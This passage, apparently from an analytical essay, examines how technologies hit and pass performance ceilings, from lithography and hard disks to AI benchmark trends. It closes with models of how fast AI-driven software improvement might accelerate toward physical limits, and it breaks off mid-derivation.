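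The figure matches the official record for jet aircraft, 3,530 kilometres per hour, which an American SR-71 spy plane set in July 1976. That record is below the limits of both flight in air and air-breathing engines. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane, had already reached 7,274 kilometres per hour in October 1967. In November 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at more than 10,000 kilometres per hour with a scramjet, an air-breathing engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound. The engine ran for only about ten seconds, after a rocket had brought the craft up to speed.

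Neither craft could hold the SR-71's record, because the record is for crewed jets that take off on their own power. The SR-71 also had turbojets that, at high speed, sent some of the air around their core, whereas a pure ramjet compresses air only by moving forward. Its pilots had to watch the temperature of the air entering the engines because the compressor could tolerate only up to about 427°C, which is a limit of that particular machine. Alexander's other explanation, that nobody wanted to pay for a successor, fits the facts much better.

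Airliners stopped getting faster when customers stopped paying for speed. Concorde flew at up to 1,340 miles per hour, according to HistoryNet. It entered service in 1976 and carried its last passengers in 2003. No airliner since then has flown faster than sound, and passengers again travel at about 560 miles per hour, roughly as fast as in the 1960s. Physics allows supersonic flight but makes it expensive. Concorde burned a lot of fuel for few seats, and many countries banned its sonic boom over land.

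### The ceiling that moved for forty years

Experts began to forecast the end of optical lithography, the printing of circuits with light, in 1977. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, examined how they reached their figures. Rebecca Henderson, an economist then at MIT, had interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry. The forecasts came from a standard formula in optics:

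smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k₁ covers the other factors in the process, such as the quality of the light-sensitive coating. In 1977 the experts took k₁ to be 1, the largest practical NA to be 0.167 and the shortest usable wavelength to be about 240 nanometres, which gives a limit of 1,440 nanometres. X-rays and electron beams have much shorter wavelengths, so they expected one of these to take over soon.

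The figure for the lens looks like a fact about glass, but it also follows from what customers wanted. A wafer is never perfectly flat, so the image has to stay sharp over some distance above and below the ideal surface. This distance is the depth of focus:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ NA²

Chipmakers asked for a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. With k₁ at 1, the wavelength cancels out of this requirement, leaving NA = 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167. When chipmakers learned to control focus more precisely, they accepted a depth equal to the smallest feature, which allows an NA of 0.5. Meanwhile, the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon made lenses that Western engineers had thought impossible, and better coatings and process control lowered k₁.

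| Assumptions | Wavelength | NA | k₁ | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in 1977 | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1 | 1,440 nm |
| Larger lenses, less depth of focus | 240 nm | 0.5 | 1 | 480 nm |
| Better coatings and control, in the laboratory | 240 nm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 240 nm |
| Water between lens and wafer, 2000s onwards | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.25 | 36 nm |

The figure in the last row is 40 times smaller than the 1977 limit. A better lens contributed a factor of 8 and a lower k₁ a factor of 4. A shorter wavelength, which the experts had thought was the only route open, contributed a factor of just 1.2. Diffraction prevents k₁ from going below 0.25 for a single exposure of closely spaced lines, but chipmakers got past that limit too by building up one pattern from several exposures.

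Henderson argues that the errors arose because engineers had refined one design for so long that they mistook the current performance of lenses, coatings and customers for absolute limits. The paper also includes a later industry forecast. In 1994, experts put the limit near 200 nanometres, which leading chipmakers were on pace to reach within three to four years, when they would have needed a replacement. *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?* (Hogan, 2002) reported that by the end of 2002 optical machines routinely printed lines narrower than that.

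Rivals to optical lithography fared badly. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. SemiWiki, a website on the chip industry, attributes its failure partly to expensive equipment but mostly to the false belief that light could not print features below 250 nanometres. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1,000 to 1,500 nanometres, but by 1994 the machines had to print 100-nanometre features to be worth buying. X-ray masks also had to be as small as the circuit, while optical masks could be five times larger and so were much easier to make accurately. The engineer Fabian Pease concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it.

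Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, eventually succeeded for the most advanced chips, but very late. Researchers in Japan made the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, and chipmakers began mass production with it around 2019. Griff Resor, writing in the trade press, recalls an industry roadmap in which optical lithography ended after 130-nanometre features and EUV was one of four possible replacements. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine needs a vacuum and mirrors instead of lenses. A bright enough light source, which fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, took longest to develop.

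Some changes in lithography happened much faster. Projection scanners, an early type of optical machine, dominated the market four years after their launch, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click* describes how the management scholars Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner looked to the surrounding ecosystems to explain such differences. A new machine is of little use until suitable masks, coatings and light sources exist, and each improvement in the old machine's masks, coatings and light sources raises the standard the new one has to meet.

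Forecasts of a limit have continued. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* reports that the head of the industry's roadmap organisation expects photolithography to reach its limits around 2029. He may be right, since features are now only tens of atoms wide and not all of the earlier ways around the limits will work again. But an engineer forecasting a limit in 1977 would also have had a formula and a good argument.

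### Clock speeds and hard disks

A chip's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. For three decades smaller transistors also meant faster clocks, because of a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor s and lower the voltage by the same factor. The heat from each square millimetre is then:

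heat = transistors × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

change in heat = s² × (1/s) × (1/s²) × s = 1

When a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by a factor of s, a chip of the same size can hold s² times as many transistors and run s times faster without getting hotter. But transistors leak more current as the voltage falls, and by about 2005 designers could no longer lower it. At a fixed voltage, the same shrinking and speedup would have multiplied the heat per square millimetre by s², or about two for each new generation, since s was about 1.4.

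Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, as Constantin notes. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at about 0.1 gigahertz in 1994 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. The fastest today reach about 6 gigahertz for short periods. This is a ceiling, and in more than twenty years no successor has restored the old rate of progress in clock speed.

When clock speeds stopped rising, chipmakers put several processors on each chip. The first of these chips were often slower in practice, because each processor often ran more slowly than its predecessor and most programs could use only one. This hardly mattered for neural networks, whose calculations are easy to split among processors. The number of operations a GPU can do per second kept doubling roughly every two years. A forecaster who correctly predicted in 2004 that clock speeds would stop at a few gigahertz would still have been wrong to conclude that AI would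 soon run out of faster hardware.

Hard disks reached several ceilings in turn. A disk stores each bit in a patch of magnetic grains. Smaller grains have lower energy barriers, so heat flips their magnetisation much sooner and the data is lost. In 1997 Stanley Charap and colleagues calculated a limit of about 40 gigabits per square inch for the disks of the time, which were magnetised parallel to their surface.

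Manufacturers had passed that figure by the early 2000s with new magnetic layers, and around 2005 they began magnetising the grains upright instead of flat, which allowed denser packing. The first disks made this way were only slightly denser than the best of the older kind. Density rose to about a terabit per square inch over the next decade, and then growth slowed sharply. The next method heats each spot with a laser so that the disk can use grains too stable to write on when cold. Seagate reached a terabit per square inch with it in a laboratory in 2012 but didn't sell such disks in volume until 2024.

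People who treated the earlier growth as a law did not anticipate the slowdown. Mark Kryder, Seagate's former chief technology officer, forecast in 2009 that a 14-terabyte pocket-sized disk would cost about $40 by 2020. In 2020, the largest such disks held 5 terabytes. "Kryder's law" has density doubling every 13 months, but *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) found a doubling time of 28 months over the whole history of magnetic storage.

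### Three stalls in AI

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a mathematical proof of AI's best-known ceiling in *Perceptrons*, a book about networks with one layer of adjustable connections. They proved that such a network cannot decide whether a figure is all in one piece, or whether it contains an odd number of dots, unless some of its detectors look at very large parts of the picture. In the simplest example, the network must decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and no choice of weights gets all four cases right.

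The proofs are still valid, but they cover only one-layer networks. Minsky and Papert suspected, but did not prove, that networks with more layers would be no more interesting. Interest and funding fell, although historians disagree about how much of this the book caused. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that the extra layers could be trained with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how much each connection contributed. Paul Werbos had described the method in 1974, so the successor existed for most of those 17 years, but hardly anyone used it.

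Multi-layer networks also started behind, and for another two decades other methods often beat them on practical tasks such as speech recognition. Most speech recognisers of the 2000s combined hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states, with simple statistical descriptions of the sounds. Nobody had calculated a ceiling for this method, but progress on recognising telephone conversations had slowed.

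In 2011, Microsoft researchers published a direct comparison of the old speech recognition method and a version with a deep neural network. After training on 309 hours of speech, the old method got 27.4% of words wrong on a standard set of conversations, and the neural network version got 18.5% wrong. The old method needed about 2,000 hours of speech to match that result. By 2017, Microsoft had reduced the error rate to 5.1%, about the level of professional transcribers.

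The change in image recognition was more abrupt. The ImageNet competition asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. These were the best results:

| Year | Error rate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 15.3% | deep network (AlexNet) |
| 2015 | 3.6% | much deeper network (ResNet) |

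The best entry without a deep network in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Someone who extended that trend would have expected little change, though two years of results are too few to establish a plateau. AlexNet belonged to a family of networks that Yann LeCun and others had been using to read handwritten digits since 1989. It needed a million labelled photographs and fast GPUs, neither of which existed in 1989.

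In speech and images, the successor had been known for about two decades but looked inferior until there was enough data and computation to train it. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with scale. But most methods that look inferior on small problems are also inferior on large ones, and they are rarely written about. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the successes that a method that looks inferior now will probably win at scale.

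### Successors that never took over

Some well-funded replacements for silicon failed. Electrons move about six times more easily through gallium arsenide than through silicon, and in the 1980s the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray chose it for the Cray-3. Cray's company delivered one machine, in 1993, and went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide is brittle and costly, and it has no equivalent of the insulating oxide that forms naturally on silicon. It is also poorly suited to the paired transistors that let CMOS chips use little power. Today it is common in lasers and the radio parts of phones but rare in processors.

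IBM worked for over a decade on computers made of superconducting switches, which change state in a few trillionths of a second at the temperature of liquid helium. It ended the programme in 1983, when it had trouble making fast enough memory and expected silicon to have nearly caught up by the time the machine was ready.

In both cases, as with X-ray lithography, the old technology kept improving while the new one was in development. Competition from a new technology sometimes makes the old one improve faster. Henderson cites research by James Utterback and Linsu Kim, which found that gas lighting improved so much in response to the electric lamp that it nearly bankrupted Edison's company. Home iceboxes also improved dramatically when electric refrigerators appeared.

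A successor technology can therefore fail because the old technology's ceiling was much higher than people thought, and progress then continues without the successor. Faster airliners failed for a different reason, and progress on speed stopped.

| Technology | Ceiling and its basis | Stall | What came next | At its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller planes | Blade tips near the speed of sound, from aerodynamics | Under 7% gain from 1934 to 1939 | Turbojet | About a fifth slower |
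| Optical lithography | 1,440 nm in 1977, from optics and customers' needs | No long stall | X-rays failed; EUV arrived around 2019 | Finer lines, lower output |
| Clock speed | Heat, once voltage stopped falling | Since 2004 | Parallel chips | Slower on most programs |
| Hard disks | About 40 gigabits per square inch in 1997, from heat | None at that figure; slow growth in the 2010s | Upright grains, then laser heating | Slightly denser |
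| One-layer networks | Minsky and Papert's proofs of 1969 | About 17 years | Backpropagation | Behind on most practical tasks |
| Speech recognition | None calculated | Slow progress in the 2000s | Deep networks | Behind until about 2010 |
| Image recognition | None calculated | A year or two | Deep networks | Behind until 2012 |
| Silicon logic | Speed of electrons in silicon | None in the 1980s | Gallium arsenide and superconductors failed | Faster switches, costly systems |
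| Airliner speed | Cost, noise and fuel | Since 2003 | Nothing | – |

### Steps and waits

Textbooks on innovation often describe a technology's performance as an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then flattening towards a ceiling. In the usual account, a successor starts out worse than the old technology, then overtakes it for good. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005) with 14 technologies from four markets. They found that performance stayed level for long periods and then jumped, rather than following a single S-curve. The performance curves of rival technologies could cross several times or not at all.

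Sood and colleagues extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, batteries, printers and computer monitors, with 804 yearly observations in total. For each they recorded the best product on sale by the measure customers cared about most, such as light per watt. They then built a model that predicts when a technology will next improve and by how much.

In the model, the average wait between steps ranges from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to 19.7 years for the incandescent bulb, with a median across technologies of about 4.5 years. Each step improves bulbs by about 12% and magnetic storage by about 42%. Optical discs had an average wait of nearly 11 years, but each step improved them more than threefold. More recent technologies tend to have shorter waits and larger steps.

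To compare forecasting methods, the researchers hid the last five years of each technology's record. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, where 0.24 means being wrong by roughly 27%. These are the median errors when each model used only the technologies' own past performance:

| Forecast | Median error |
|---|---|
| Steps and waits | 0.20 |
| No change at all | 0.24 |
| Three kinds of S-curve | 0.27 to 0.31 |
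| Steady exponential growth | 0.45 |

Assuming no change for five years worked better than any of the S-curves and much better than assuming exponential growth. When the researchers added information such as the number of competing technologies, their own model's error fell to 0.13, but the S-curves and the exponential still did worse than assuming no change.

Some rival technologies in this sample also overtook each other more than once. Liquid-crystal monitors first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, the tubes regained the lead for a few years, and liquid crystals took the lead for good in 2001. Sony kept investing in tubes after 1996 and later had to form a joint venture with Samsung to make liquid-crystal screens.

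The steps may be sharper in this data than in reality. Sood and colleagues assumed that nothing improved between the steps they recorded, but a laboratory can make steady progress for years while the products on sale stay the same. They also left out prices and research spending. But if a wait of four or five years is ordinary, a flat period of a year or two is poor evidence that a technology has reached its ceiling. Leading AI models have improved several times a year, so such a pause would be more unusual for them than for batteries. It still would not show whether a ceiling was the cause.

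### Which cases people remember

This evidence can't be used to estimate how likely a successor is to arrive in time, because people tend to learn about a technology's ceiling when something better has replaced it. People write about the propeller when they write about the jet, but few write about a product that reached its limit decades ago and is still in use. Sood and colleagues chose markets that each had several competing technologies, so their sample excludes markets where no successor appeared. People remember the three AI cases because neural networks won, so those cases have the same problem.

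Forecasters' mistakes are also more likely to be retold than their successes. A failed prediction that optical lithography would reach its limit in the 1980s makes a better anecdote than a correct prediction that clock speeds would stop rising, so the cases above can't show how often experts overestimate or underestimate a limit.

A fairer test would list every technology that experts considered close to its limit in, say, 1980, and follow all of them. Henderson did something like this for a single technology, optical lithography, by collecting successive forecasts of its limits. For more than fifteen years, the experts always underestimated how far it could improve. But Henderson chose optical lithography because of its "unexpectedly long old age", so it cannot be treated as representative of the others.

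Belief in a ceiling can also affect whether a technology keeps improving. Henderson warns that when companies expect a technology to reach its limit, they may move money to its rivals, and the old technology stops improving for lack of investment. If X-rays had replaced light in the early 1980s, the record would have seemed to confirm the limit of 1,440 nanometres, and nobody would have found out how much lenses could improve.

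## Can a ceiling, or the date of the next paradigm, be read off a trend?

Some forecasters turn to AI's own record because the histories of other technologies do not give the odds that AI is near a ceiling. They fit a flattening curve to past measurements and take its upper limit as the ceiling. Others use only the age of a trend to estimate how much longer it will last.

### Why early growth barely constrains the ceiling

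The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

S(t) = M / (1 + exp(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, α is the early growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when the curve has reached half of M. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is close to:

S(t) ≈ M exp(−αt₀) × exp(αt)

This is plain exponential growth. Early measurements determine α and the product M exp(−αt₀), but not M itself. A ceiling ten times higher fits equally well if the midpoint comes about 3.3 doubling times later. The two curves below start at about 1 and at first double in every period:

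| Periods | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 |
| 14 | 99 | 942 |

After four periods the curves differ by only 12%, which is less than the error in many measurements.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to see how far off the fits could be. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling will be accurate to within 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. But a forecaster can't easily check whether the data cover half of the curve, because that depends on the unknown ceiling.

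Ceilings estimated by fitting a curve to a trend also tend to be too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow. To compensate, he runs several fits with different weights and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

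### A forecast that AI would level off

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, two of them at its Wharton School, fitted S-curves to data from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the human time for tasks that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR fits this formula to each model's results:

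chance of success = 1 / (1 + (human time ÷ horizon)^β)

Here β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, so the ceiling here would be between three and four hours.

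Only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed midpoint, so there was little evidence of a slowdown. The fit also minimised the error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the horizon's logarithm. A ten-minute error counts as much for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, as for a model with a two-hour horizon, so the newest models almost entirely determine the curve. Their horizons had risen roughly in a straight line, and an S-curve is also roughly straight near its midpoint.

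A more elaborate model splits ability into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" covers pretraining and ordinary later training, and "reasoning" covers what models gain from training to reason in writing. Each part follows its own S-curve, and the two γs set how much each contributes. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

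METR's measurements overtook both forecasts before the two diverged. A time horizon that doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes would reach a little over four hours in July 2026. But according to the log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

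In November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. A working week of forty hours is more than ten times the ceiling of the simple Wharton curve.

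The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, but they would have to be very wrong for that ceiling to hold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would still leave a horizon of about 17 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

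Ge and colleagues wrote that they aimed only to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to give a rigorous forecast. The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports their point. It fits four models to METR's data equally well, but the models' forecasts differ widely. METR itself rejects logistic fits because small differences in the early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

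Extrapolating an exponential can also fail badly. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to estimate that models answering without written reasoning would reach a 30-minute time horizon by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from the same project, estimates that Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

The shape of the trend also depends on the unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizon grows exponentially when measured in human time, but the trend would bend in different places if it were plotted by task difficulty.

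### Forecasting from a trend's age

Scott Alexander's May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids lists cases where people expected a trend to flatten too soon. The Wharton forecast comes first, and official forecasts of solar power come second. Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process behind a trend, as with an epidemic whose rate of spread is known. For people who don't understand the process, he recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

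The formula follows from one assumption. Suppose a trend lasts L years in total, and we come across it at a random moment, when it is T years old. The fraction already over, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within t more years if T/L is greater than T/(T + t), so:

chance of ending within t years = t / (T + t)

Alexander's example is a geyser with a sign that shows the time since its last eruption. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, the chance of another in the next hour is 60/70, or 86%. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

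He dates the era of scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within the next two years is 2/9, or 22%. He says it should last another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The average is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to very long trends.

The companion essay, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, applies the same rule to breakthroughs. It is a reply to people who think that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. The chance reaches one in four when t is a third of T. The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance of another breakthrough as large within three years. Alexander also does the calculation for deep learning, which he dates to 2010. The same formula gives these waits for four of the breakthroughs he lists:

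| Breakthrough | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

### What the formula leaves to judgement

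The forecast depends mostly on which row one chooses. That choice depends on how large a breakthrough AGI needs, which can't be calculated from the formula. The list is also subjective. For example, it leaves out backpropagation, which made multi-layer networks trainable.

The age of the current trend is just as debatable. Epoch AI compared several curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. On three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, the best fit was a pair of trends, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models that rises two to three times as fast. Alexander's rule counts from the last time a trend changed shape. If that was in 2024, the trend is two years old, and the chance that it ends within two more years is 50% rather than 22%. It could end by speeding up instead of slowing down, since the last change was an acceleration.

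The assumption that people ask at a random moment is also doubtful. They mostly ask when the next breakthrough will come while the field is busy, which is often soon after the last one. On Alexander's list, 43 years passed between multi-layer networks and deep learning. Someone who applied the formula in 1970 would have given even odds of a comparable breakthrough by 1973. The formula would have given the right odds on average if people had asked equally often throughout those 43 years, but if most people ask early, most will expect the next breakthrough too soon.

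Alexander considers whether new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He thinks growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems now help them, so he regards his estimates as an upper bound on the wait.

Evidence from inside Anthropic partly supports him. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no strong diminishing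 returns. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, thinks some of the faster progress came from gains being easier to find, for instance in reinforcement learning (Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*). If researchers were running out of ideas, gains would be getting harder to find.

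However, finding a successor to present methods is a different task from speeding up work on them, and it takes judgement about what to try. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its staff could use. Faisal reports that the staff found none of them good enough. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar" on this task, and a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. For now, AI probably speeds up the arrival of a new paradigm less than it speeds up ordinary research.

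### Would scaling resume where it stopped?

In the Astral Codex Ten essay on paradigms, Alexander also argues that laboratories have no reason to risk much on an alternative as long as language models turn more computation into better results. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried proposals they already had. Progress would then resume from where it had stopped, at the same rate. On this view, the trend in language models is the best forecast of AI progress even if language models never become AGI.

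The arrival of reasoning models is the best evidence for this. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years after GPT-4, yet METR's time horizon kept growing. Ge and colleagues also describe reasoning taking over as base ability levelled off. They interpret METR's exponential as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep arriving, which they don't consider guaranteed. Alexander thinks it is likely. There has been only one clear handover of this kind since 2019, which is too few to settle whether breakthroughs will continue.

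Marketers used to tell Modis that a competitor's new product could upset his forecasts. He would answer that competitors had launched many such products during the years the data covered, so the curve already allowed for them. A trend can allow for new paradigms in the same way only if several arrived during the years it covers.

The shift to reasoning models was also easy because developers kept the transformer. A new architecture might at first perform worse than what it replaces, as the turbojet did, or show its advantage only at scale, as the transformer did. So laboratories might have to scale up several candidates before they knew which one worked.

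Alexander expects this to go quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power now exists. He may be right about the hardware, but if a new design still needed two years of engineering, the date by which the chance reaches one in four would move from three years away to five. That delay matters less if the successor already exists. Backpropagation and deep networks both existed for more than a decade before they took over, so the wait for an invention can be very different from the wait for its success.

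### The case that a successor is needed and far away

Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both think language models are the wrong route to AGI. In Alexander's summary, LeCun expects the first AGI to use deep learning but not a language model, while Marcus expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Marcus has also criticised METR's graph, arguing in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that a graph can be intriguing without meaning very much.

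Recent measurements give their position some support. Models have improved fastest on the checkable tasks that suit reinforcement learning. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizon with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Faisal gives the real-work figures as about 16 and 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

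If judgement needs a kind of learning that present methods lack, scaling could keep improving results on checkable tasks without ever providing that learning. The trend would continue, so laboratories would have little reason to look for a new paradigm, and the few months of confusion that Alexander describes would never begin. But models are improving at judgement too, as METR's evaluation-design task shows, which weakens this argument. METR has too few such tasks to estimate how fast they are improving.

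Even if LeCun and Marcus are right that AGI needs a new paradigm, they still need a reason to think it is far off. Alexander's formula gives a 36% chance of a breakthrough as large as the transformer within five years, and a 24% chance of one as large as deep learning. A sceptic who says the next paradigm will probably take longer than five years therefore agrees with the formula. Alexander concludes that a chance of about one in four is too high to dismiss the risks of AGI as remote.

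## How does the height of the ceiling change forecasts of an AI takeoff?

Alexander's formula leaves out who does the research. If AI did all of it, each improvement in AI would help to find the next one, and progress might keep speeding up. Forecasters most often discuss a version of this called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays the same. Such progress must stop at a physical limit, if nothing stops it earlier. In the standard model, the effect of a higher ceiling on takeoff speed is more complicated than a simple increase.

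### Returns to research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) introduces the model with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. The second doubling takes as long as the first if it requires exactly twice as many papers, because there are also twice as many AIs to write them.

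The general rule is:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Here r, the returns to software research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. The length of each doubling follows in three steps:

1. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
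2. After each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per month.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before, which is the same as 2^−(1−1/r).

Doublings take equally long if r is exactly 1, get shorter if r is above 1, and get longer if r is below 1. In the example with papers, r is about 0.6 when progress slows and 1.7 when it speeds up.

### A ceiling of 2 or 12 orders of magnitude

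Without a ceiling, the model breaks down when r is above 1, because it produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time. At r = 2, for example, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so all of them together take only 3.4 times as long as the first. A ceiling limits the number of doublings. Each order of magnitude (OOM) takes about 3.3 doublings, so a ceiling of 2 OOMs allows about 6.6 doublings and a ceiling of 12 OOMs allows about 40.

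This table gives the time needed to reach each ceiling, as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes:

| r | Ceiling of 2 OOMs | Ceiling of 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18 | 400,000 |
| 0.9 | 8.3 | 260 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 40 |
| 1.2 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that software efficiency might double in a month or two once AI does the research, compared with about six months when they wrote. If the first doubling takes a month and r = 2, raising the ceiling from the low one to the high one would increase the total improvement from a hundredfold to a trillionfold, but would lengthen the takeoff only from 3.1 months to 3.4.

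At r = 0.7, software takes a year and a half to reach the lower of the same two ceilings and 33,000 years to reach the higher one. It still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare to a year of progress in leading AI systems from software, chips and spending combined. Progress then keeps slowing, even though software has used less than 2 of the 12 available orders of magnitude. Distant physical limits are therefore not enough to predict a fast takeoff, because its speed also depends on r.

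The model's last steps at r = 2 are not believable. The final doubling before 12 orders of magnitude would take about four seconds, but companies take months to train a large model. Eth and Davidson reply that better software can also shorten training. For example, a company with a 30-fold gain in efficiency could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and a factor of 10 to train a larger model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

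A delay of this kind makes the length of a takeoff depend more on the ceiling. If every doubling takes at least a week, reaching the low ceiling at r = 2 still takes a little over three months, but reaching the high one takes about eleven months.

### What happens if returns fall on the way up

A constant r means that research works as well one step below the ceiling as it did at the start. At the ceiling r has to be zero, since no amount of effort could improve anything, so it must fall at some point. Epoch AI's GATE, a model of how AI might affect the economy, includes such a decline for computer hardware. It multiplies the growth rate by a factor that depends on the present efficiency H:

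factor = (log H_max − log H) ÷ (log H_max − log H_start)

The factor is 1 at the start, a half when hardware has covered half of the orders of magnitude, and 0 at the maximum. Applying the same idea to the returns to software research gives:

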